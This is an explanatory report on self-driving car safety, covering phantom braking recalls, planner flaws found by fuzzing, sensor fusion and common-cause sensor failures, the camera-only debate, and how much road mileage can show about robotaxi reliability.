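In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. NHTSA concluded that the slowdowns hadn't reduced the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. It closed the case, citing the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers."

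The physics supports this for most traffic. If a car slows by 20 miles per hour and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 30 metres per second, that would cause a collision only if the driver behind were following by less than half a second. But Tesla's drivers also kept many of these episodes short by overriding the braking, which nobody in a driverless taxi could do.

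Some of the complaint data coincided with Tesla's mid-2021 switch to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but NHTSA also found that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage, so part of the decline may reflect fading publicity. The figures also do not show whether Tesla improved its detection or made the cars slower to brake for real hazards, a concern in the low-visibility investigation.

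NHTSA stressed that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists. Courts have also considered whether phantom braking makes a car unfit to sell, even without a crash. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) describes a German ruling that phantom braking made Autopilot on a Model 3 defective, and a US judge's refusal to dismiss a class action by owners. The German case had moved to a higher court by then.

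Hard braking by Zoox's automated driving system contributed to injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after motorcyclists ran into the backs of two Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. Both were converted test cars with safety drivers aboard. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) gives a final count of four collisions, three of which involved an injury. One of the four didn't meet the criteria for the agency's crash-reporting order, and NHTSA identified it by analysing Zoox's records of hard braking.

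On 13 March 2025, Zoox filed a recall of 258 vehicles over two software faults. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the car might brake too hard for a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the traffic light turned green. The software could also wrongly predict a collision with a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and brake hard, which made a real collision more likely.

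In both cases the cyclist or motorcyclist was real, so the software either mispredicted where they would go or responded wrongly. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), Zoox had updated every affected driverless vehicle by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall. NHTSA closed its investigation after Zoox presented data showing that the update had resolved these incidents.

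Braking can also injure the people inside. Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The article summarises a 2026 TechCrunch report on injury records that employers had filed with the US workplace safety regulator.

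According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking, and in at least two other cases the car also braked for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking for debris that didn't exist.

Not all of these injuries came from false positives. SlashGear reports that a Waymo test driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. If the children were in danger, braking was correct even though it injured the driver. Some of the Zoox stops followed a "nogo" event, in which the automated system shuts down because of an internal problem.

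Waymo told TechCrunch that safety was its main priority and cited the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said it took the injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the number of injuries was minimal compared with its millions of test miles. BGR's account of the replies includes no injury rate from either company. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies, particularly Waymo, drove more test miles, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean worse software. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their converted Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The workplace records leave out passengers, so they don't show how often such injuries happen on public rides.

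Excessive caution also seems to be the usual error in serious crashes where Waymo's cars were partly at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that Waymo's mistakes were almost always overly cautious ones. In one case, a car stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Stopping for objects beside the road

A car can stop needlessly even when perception has located every object correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues examined the planning software in two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Apollo. They built a tool called PlanFuzz that moves objects around in simulated scenes to search for cases where the car gives up a manoeuvre it could safely complete, for example by stopping for a box that lies entirely off the road.

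PlanFuzz found nine such flaws across three planners. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could trigger emergency braking, and one could keep the car from reaching its destination. In case studies using simulation and recorded data from real vehicles, cardboard boxes and parked bicycles beside the road made the car stop on an empty street or at an empty intersection.

One flaw in Apollo came from its planner keeping a fixed 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object. The planner treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. If a lane is 2.8 metres wide with a box just outside each edge, the margins reduce the usable width to 2 metres. The car stops, although it could pass with about 34 centimetres to spare on each side. A planner that compared the consequences of stopping and passing might instead drive past at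 walking pace, since touching a box at that speed would do little damage.

Wan and colleagues were looking for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but the same stops can happen without an attacker. Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, said in a statement from UC Irvine (2022) that the vehicles can't distinguish objects left deliberately from those left by accident. Although the statement refers to "driverless vehicles" in general, the team tested only the open-source software, so the results don't show how often a commercial taxi would stop for a roadside box.

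There is some evidence that commercial cars behave similarly. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo that stayed stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner, although Waymo hadn't published a cause. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come.

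## Combining sensors, and when they fail together

A car's sensors often give conflicting evidence about the same object. When the sun is low, lidar may record a clump of points 60 metres ahead where the camera image shows only glare. Sensor fusion has to turn these readings into one estimate for the planner, and how it handles the conflict depends largely on the stage at which the software combines the data.

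### Raw data, features or finished lists

Early fusion combines nearly raw data. The review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) gives the example of projecting radar points onto the camera image. Weak evidence from two sensors can then add up before any detector discards it. But *RadarXFormer* (2026) warns that this method is highly sensitive to errors in alignment and timing. With the half-degree misalignment described earlier, the software would receive lidar points in the shape of a box but with the colour of the road beside it, and nothing in the data would mark this as a conflict.

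In mid-level fusion, a separate neural network turns each sensor's data into features (learned numerical summaries). The software places these features on a shared overhead map of the surroundings, called a bird's-eye view, and another network finds objects in it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends this level for combining sensors within one vehicle but adds that no level is best everywhere. When sensors disagree, the result depends on weights the network learned in training, so engineers can't easily tell which sensor's data determined it or why.

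Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and merges the finished object lists. According to the 2025 survey *All You Need for Object Detection*, this handles partial sensor failure well but depends heavily on each detector's accuracy. Late fusion also loses weak evidence. If the camera and lidar detectors each give the same object a score of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.35, neither list includes it.

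Late fusion needs an explicit rule for when detectors disagree. Suppose each detector misses 1 of every 100 hazards and gives a false alarm for 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes, and their errors are independent.

| The car reacts if an object is reported by | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two detectors | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two detectors | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 million |
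| At least two of three detectors | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330,000 |

A fixed rule ignores how well each sensor is working. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an object ahead before the car checks its sensors. Lidar detects 90% of real objects and reports an object 1% of the time when nothing is there. The camera has the same false report rate but misses only 2% of real objects in good light. If lidar reports an object and the camera doesn't, the probability that the object is real is about 1.8%. If glare makes the camera miss 80% of real objects, that probability rises to 42%. With the 2% braking threshold from the previous section, the car should brake in glare but not in good light.

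The right weighting can also differ between objects in the same scene. Fog affects the whole view, but a distant car may have too few lidar points while a nearby one has plenty. *SARFusion* (2026) therefore combines an estimate of conditions across the scene with evidence about each candidate object to select the camera, lidar or fused result for that object.

### When a fused network loses a sensor

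A fused network can fail almost completely when one sensor stops, even if the others work perfectly. Zhang and colleagues, whose results in simulated weather appeared earlier, also removed sensor data from the nuScenes recordings. Without lidar data but with all six cameras intact, the seven standard camera-and-lidar detectors they compared scored between 0.0 and 0.1 out of 100, while a detector built for cameras alone scored 32.6.

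The cause lies in training, when a network can reduce its errors fastest by relying on lidar's direct distance measurements and may learn little about finding objects from images alone. When lidar fails, its share of the combined features changes to values the network never encountered in training. These values can suppress the camera features, which are still good. *CrossRay3D* (2025) points to a simpler problem in TransFusion, one of the seven, which can't complete its two stages without lidar.

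Developers can counter this by randomly removing a sensor from some training examples, a method called modality dropout. Zhang and colleagues used both sensors in half of the examples, cameras alone in a quarter and lidar alone in a quarter. The table shows average precision for BEVFusion-MIT, a widely used detector, with and without their changes. CMT and MEFormer are earlier detectors designed to tolerate missing sensors.

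| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras | Lidar limited to 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 | 20.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 11.8 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 | 41.7 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 49.9 |

Dropout alone helped when lidar was missing but made the detector worse in every other test condition. Grace-BEV, the researchers' own method, adds a second way to place image features on the bird's-eye map. One path uses lidar distances, and the other estimates distance from the images. A small network called a router mixes the two, and another block adjusts the weight of each feature before detection.

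Training happens in three phases. First, the image-only path starts from an existing camera detector and trains without lidar. Next, the router and fusion block train with dropout while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, the whole system trains together. The order matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the score was 41.6 with both sensors but 4.8 without lidar. When they kept the three phases but never removed lidar in training, the score without lidar was 5.2.

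The method also helped with partial failures. It raised the score from 34.3 to 59.9 when each object had a 50% chance of losing its lidar points, and from 41.2 to 46.9 when only four lidar beams were left. Two other detectors, BEVFusion-AD and GraphBEV, followed the same pattern, scoring 34.7 and 34.2 after complete lidar loss.

These improvements are real, but the main one looks larger than it is because it starts from zero. Without lidar, Grace-BEV does about as well as the camera-only detector. MEFormer does better without lidar, but it has about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV. The router's weights are also a poor guide to how well a sensor is working. The average weight on the lidar-guided path fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 when there was no lidar data, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this number is not a calibrated estimate of reliability.

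The simulated failures were also unusually clear-cut. A total loss of data is easy to detect, so a car could switch to a camera-only network when its lidar stops sending data. The network had also been trained on the same kind of blank inputs. Zhang and colleagues did test misalignment of up to 5 degrees and delays of up to three frames, and Grace-BEV outperformed the original detector in both cases. In the most severe simulated snow, however, it raised the score only from 0.5 to 2.5. The researchers list real weather and other joint failures of cameras and lidar as future work.

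Using one good sensor could be better than combining it with a faulty one, because bad data can be more harmful than missing data. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that corrupted input from one sensor lowered leading camera-and-lidar systems' scores for labeling lidar points and grouping them into objects by 5 to 16 percentage points. The paper's own method estimates when the camera features are unreliable and gives them less weight. Its score fell by 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for an existing method.

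*MambaFusion* supports the case for dropout. After training that removed sensors with a probability of 15%, it kept 85% of its average precision without cameras and 67% without lidar. The paper says this preserves essential safety margins, but an average score can't show that, because the objects missed without lidar could include a pedestrian directly ahead.

### The redundancy sum

Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying failure rates. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 in 10,000 hazards, and the car reacts if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 1 in 100 million hazards.

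Now suppose 1% of each sensor's misses come from a condition that blinds both, such as heavy spray. This is a common-cause failure. If *p* is the miss rate of each sensor and *β* is the share of misses with a common cause, the joint miss rate is

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

The common cause leads to 1 missed hazard in a million, and misses that coincide by chance add about 1 in 100 million. The car therefore misses about 1 hazard in a million, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming that the sensors fail independently. The common cause would add no more than chance does if it accounted for at most about 1 miss in 10,000.

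Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons lowers this joint miss rate far more than improving one the car already has. If engineers cut the lidar's independent misses to a tenth, the rate falls by less than 1%. A third sensor that the same spray blinds would leave the rate at about 1 in a million. But a radar that also misses 1 in 10,000 hazards, and whose misses are independent of the spray, would lower it to about 1 in 10 billion.

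Different software doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights. Even the most varied networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two detectors have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, both miss at a rate of *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.60, the detectors in the example would both miss at a rate of 6 in 100,000, so the second would catch only 40% of the first one's misses.

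Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation further, but not enough to provide the benefit expected from independence. Special training could bring the correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. These were toy tasks, so the figure of 0.60 can't be applied to a camera and a lidar on a road, but the results do show that independence needs to be tested.

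The way sensor data is combined can also cause sensors to fail together. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that feeding every sensor into a single model of the world makes the sensors redundant but not independent. It proposes two separate channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely if the other is unavailable. This would stop a corrupted camera feature from spoiling the lidar result. But a radar-and-lidar channel can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it may be better suited to bringing the car to a safe stop than to continuing the trip.

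### Conditions that affect cameras and lidar together

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which presents Mobileye's safety model, assumes that sensor errors are approximately independent. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the mistakes differ, because a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that isn't there. Some errors do differ in this way, but lidar also misses objects in fog, as the earlier tests showed, and those misses can coincide with the camera's.

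*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) searched for such overlaps systematically using HAZOP, a safety engineering method that combines each part of a system with prompts such as "more", "less" and "no" to suggest what could go wrong. For example, combining "no" with an object's reflectance suggests a surface so dark that it returns no lidar signal. Five experts produced 136 lidar hazards and linked each to an existing entry in a list of stereo camera hazards.

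They then checked for joint problems in A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. They ran image classifiers on about 41,000 frames to look for three camera hazards. The classifiers flagged 3,455 frames, and people inspected the lidar data for each one. The table leaves out the 48 cases in which the classifier was wrong.

| Camera hazard | Frames | Lidar mildly affected | Lidar strongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
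| Overexposure | 2,690 | 224 (8%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Particles such as spray or fog | 623 | 245 (39%) | 181 (29%) |
| Underexposure | 94 | 38 (40%) | 14 (15%) |

In the particle frames, lidar points were missing from the road and from other vehicles, often because of spray from wet highways. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a condition ordinary drivers meet regularly can impair both camera and lidar. Overexposure rarely affected lidar, but in many of those frames the bright area was sky, where lidar had nothing to detect. A2D2 has no night scenes, so the underexposed areas were dark objects in daylight, such as black signs.

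The percentages aren't miss rates, because a degraded point cloud may still be enough to detect a car. Successive frames also show nearly the same scene, and the A2D2 lidar data had already been cleaned. Still, if spray strongly affects lidar in a large share of the frames where it degrades the camera image, assuming that only 1% of misses have a common cause looks optimistic for wet highways.

Sensors can also fail together in clear weather, for some of the same reasons. In the laboratory, Zendel and colleagues placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost lidar. A glass pitcher returned 23% as many points as a plain reference surface, and nearly all of them were in the wrong place, many on the wall behind. An empty acrylic stand returned only 5%, but the lidar measured it accurately once it held a sheet of paper. Clear glass is also transparent to a camera, so both sensors may register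 a glass barrier as open space. Very black paint returned plenty of points at this range, though they were about 2 centimetres off. These tests used one lidar at very short range, so they are more useful for showing how lidar can fail than for predicting its performance on the road.

Radar avoids many of these optical problems but can share others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary object that both radar and lidar software fail to separate from the background, even though the sensors use different physics. According to the paper, using different kinds of sensors can reduce such shared weaknesses but not remove them entirely.

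### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras alone for both its robotaxis and its driver assistance. In an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati, Elon Musk wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor should take priority when they disagree. The experiments above partly support this concern, since corrupted data from one sensor can make a fused system perform worse than a single good sensor.

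But when one sensor reports a clear road and another reports an obstacle, the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down while it gathers more evidence. Removing the second sensor would hide the conflict without correcting any error in the first. An extra sensor is worth including if it is accurate enough, and the software weights its data well enough, to justify the false alarms it adds.

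Musk has made a narrower, stronger argument. In messages published in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he agreed that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. His argument was plausible given the limits of older radars, but it is weaker now that Waymo and others use imaging radar.

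Tesla also argues that because people drive with their eyes, a camera and a good enough neural network should in principle be able to do the same. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, says the company is proving wrong the experts who insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*. Tesla also points out that cameras are cheaper than lidar. Vehicle cost affects how quickly a service can grow, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes, so a cheaper car that was equally safe could bring the benefits to more people.

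Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts the point about human eyes. In a talk described in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla's camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), he called cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he claimed that "weak sensing" makes safety level off before it reaches the much higher standard he wants for driverless cars. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar revealed a pedestrian the camera could barely see, and a Waymo that drove itself back to the depot with a branch stuck over a sensor. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that lidar can compensate for a blinded camera but not how often it does.

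Dolgov also said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because each contributes something different to a single picture. A colleague, Srikanth Thirumalai, had described lidar and radar to Fortune (2025) as "an additional safety net". Both descriptions can be true, because lidar can back up a camera for some tasks but not for others. Where the sensors do different jobs, multiplying their miss rates is wrong, because losing either sensor leaves its job undone.

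Waymo overstates its evidence when it argues that more than 200 million driverless miles make it clear that cameras aren't enough. Its cars drove those miles with all three kinds of sensor, so the record shows that the combination can work but isn't direct evidence about cameras alone. A fairer test would be to retrain Waymo's perception software for cameras only, run it on recordings of the same drives and count the extra missed hazards. Neither Waymo's post nor Electrek's account of the talk includes such a comparison.

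There is less evidence that Tesla's approach works without a supervisor. By August 2026 the company had reported 380,000 driverless miles, according to Electrek, compared with Waymo's 220 million. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post report in which former employees and others described more crashes and near misses after Tesla disabled radar. Those accounts are worrying, but they don't include published rates. The US investigation of Tesla's crashes in poor visibility, which includes the "Radar Saves Us" document, may provide better evidence.

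On present evidence, lidar and radar clearly help a car measure distance, see in the dark and see through some conditions that blind a camera. Multi-sensor cars have also operated without drivers on a far larger scale than camera-only cars. Nobody has shown that a camera-only car can't be as safe, particularly if it slows down or stays parked when visibility is poor. That would narrow its operational design domain, and the car would need to recognise poor visibility in time.

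Adding sensors doesn't guarantee that a car will respond correctly to its surroundings. The cars Waymo recalled over the Phoenix pole, over chains and gates, and over flooded roads all had several kinds of sensor, as did those Zoox recalled over smoke. In the pole and flood cases, detection was apparently not the main problem.

Crash counts can't settle the dispute either, because human drivers supervise most of Tesla's miles. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99.8% of those errors. It will crash once every 5 million miles, after making 500 errors. A driverless system that makes only one error in that distance, with nobody to correct it, will have the same crash rate. Tesla's figures for supervised driving may also leave out some of the worst crashes because, as Senator Markey's office has pointed out, a severe crash can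 destroy the equipment that reports it to the company.

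## What road mileage can and cannot show about reliability

A clean record over a short distance is weak evidence that a car is reliable, even if no supervisor was there to correct its errors, as a simple calculation shows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is then exp(−*rn*). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, and at some rate the chance drops to 5%:

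exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been observed. If a car drives 300,000 miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three in 300,000 miles, or one per 100,000. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record can't show that.

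A single failure doesn't make the record useless. It raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and three failures raise it to 7.8.

The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same from mile to mile, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that somebody counts every failure. Any of these assumptions can be false for a robotaxi fleet.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". Even if this claim is accurate, it rules out only rates above one notable incident per 127,000 miles. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* notes that an average American drives more than 380,000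 miles in a lifetime.

The table shows how human drivers would have done over the same distance. The rate for crashes serious enough to report to the police comes from Smart Cities Dive's report on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Waymo calculated the next three rates for human drivers on the kinds of streets its cars use. The death rate is the national figure for 2025 from NHTSA (2026).

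| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 1.5 | 21% | 740,000 |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 1.4 | 24% | 800,000 |
| Crash with an air bag deployment | 1.61 | 0.6 | 54% | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.08 | 92% | 14 million |
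| Death | 0.011 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 273 million |

A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of covering 380,000 miles without a police-reportable crash, and would almost certainly have no deaths. Even if Tesla's cars had no police-reportable crashes over that distance, they could be much safer than human drivers or crash nearly twice as often. The benchmarks for human drivers come from Waymo's cities, so they are only a rough guide to the cities where Tesla operates.

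About six weeks later, Tesla announced that it had reached a million unsupervised miles. A million miles without a police-reportable crash would be enough to show a lower crash rate than human drivers have, but Electrek reports only the distance.

The word "notable" weakens the claim further. Elluswamy said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Human crash rates include drivers whom somebody else hit, so a fair comparison has to include such cases for Tesla too. A stationary car may also have contributed to the collision, for example if it braked to a halt for a shadow and the driver behind ran into it. Unless Tesla explains why its cars had stopped, outsiders can't tell whether a perception error played a part.

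Electrek counts at least 17 robotaxi incidents in government records by May 2026. These don't disprove Elluswamy's claim, because many may have happened with a safety monitor aboard. CTV News reports that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, only 380,000 of those miles without a monitor.

In August, a Tesla robotaxi drove through a row of plastic posts in Austin. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* contrasted video of the event with the company's claim of an "impeccable" record. Tesla might reasonably consider such a harmless event too minor to be notable, but it reveals more about how the car judges its surroundings than most minor collisions do. A count of zero notable events is useful only if the company defines what it will count before the driving starts, for example any crash in which an air bag deploys.

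### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, is the classic statement of the problem. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so by the rule of three the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would have taken about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

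That distance is enough only if no deaths occur. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires a count of about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count of *k* deaths is about 1.96/√*k* as a share of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went into use.

The US death rate has barely changed since then. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, which gives a distance of 273 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the time of year probably explains part of that drop. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* shows that the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter of 2014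 to 1.17 in the last.

Companies can now log miles much faster than RAND's hypothetical fleet. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total through March was just over 220 million (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would cover Kalra and Paddock's distance in about 16 months.

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance required for the test at the 2025 death rate, but this doesn't mean that its cars have passed. The company reports deaths only as part of the category "serious injury or worse", and explains that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. A single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles, even if another driver caused the crash.

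The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes rural highways and freeways. If we apply it anyway, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet half as deadly would have one or two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

### The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less

Injury crashes are common enough to measure. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo found about 183 of them, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected from the human benchmark. It found three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. There were also 82% fewer crashes with an air bag deployment. Random variation in Waymo's counts gives a range of about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

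This is the strongest public evidence that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers, and luck can't plausibly explain it. Any serious doubt has to be about the human benchmark.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where its cars operate. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury-crash benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The researchers also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both have crashed, so counting the collision once would make human drivers look safer than they are.

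Police records miss crashes that nobody reports. Waymo uses a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. The air bag comparison doesn't use this adjustment and still shows an 82% reduction.

Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are aboard to be injured in a crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its figures include injuries to people outside the car. The similar drop in crashes that deploy air bags makes this reply convincing. Empty seats may explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not much.

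IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. IIHS researchers began with the crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, which left 736 on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from the details of each crash whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of the 736, 159 met that standard, including 64 that involved a Waymo operating without a human driver.

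Over about 50 million miles, the driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers had in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, a reduction close to Waymo's own figure.

The method depends on judging which crashes were likely to be reported. The researchers classified a crash as unlikely to be reported if, for instance, someone complained of pain but left the scene. The results also varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own analysis shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to be wary of results for a single city.

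IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its study isn't a completely separate check because both analyses use crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that Waymo volunteers. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Zoox or for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles, a follow-up to one by the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. They had 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

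Waymo counted two injury crashes involving a single vehicle, compared with the 72 predicted by the benchmark. This category would normally include hitting a pole or debris, so the known collisions with such objects have rarely hurt anyone. IIHS's figures on rear-end crashes are the most relevant to needless braking. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Needless braking hasn't made Waymos more likely than other cars to be hit from behind, but it may be one reason the second reduction is smaller, though a car also has limited control over the driver behind it.

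Crash counts are much less informative without mileage. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling.

### Weak conditions and avoided weather

An overall failure rate is an average of the rates in different conditions, weighted by exposure, the distance driven in each one:

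*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of miles driven in the first condition and *r*₁ is the failure rate in that condition. A condition with a very small share of miles hardly affects the total, even if its failure rate is high.

Waymo's comparison doesn't give the share of the 270 million miles driven in dense fog. If it were 0.1%, the cars would have driven 270,000 miles in fog, and having no failures over that distance would rule out only failure rates above one per 90,000 fog miles. For crashes with a serious injury, that rate is about 50 times the human benchmark for all weather. Human drivers may also crash more often in fog, so comparing both in fog would probably show a smaller gap. But that comparison requires human mileage in fog, and the traffic data behind Waymo's benchmark is only an annual average.

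Three such crashes would barely change the overall results. They would raise Waymo's total from 183 injury crashes to 186, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

Collecting enough fog miles by ordinary driving isn't practical. To show a serious-injury crash rate below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles in fog without such a crash. If 0.1% of all driving is in fog, the fleet would have to drive 14 billion miles in total, which would take about 70 years at its recent pace.

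A company can also limit its cars' exposure to dangerous conditions on purpose. Waymo protects passengers when it pauses service because of floods, as it did after its flooding recall, but the cars then log no miles in floods, so their record doesn't show how they would cope. The human benchmark includes people who drove through the storm.

Avoiding bad weather probably explains little of Waymo's overall advantage. Suppose people do 5% of their driving in heavy rain and crash three times as often there. A fleet that parked in heavy rain, and otherwise drove exactly as people do, would have 9% fewer crashes per mile, far short of Waymo's 82%. The larger problem is that the mileage provides little or no evidence about conditions the fleet rarely or never meets. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so even 271 million miles provide almost no evidence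 of how its cars drive in snow.

### Heavy-tailed hazards

A company that knows its cars struggle in fog can search its records for foggy drives, but not for hazards that nobody has thought to list. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing each unexpected hazard as it turns up may not make a car safe enough, because there may be a vast number of others, each extremely rare but together fairly common. A distribution in which rare events make up a large share of the total is called heavy-tailed.

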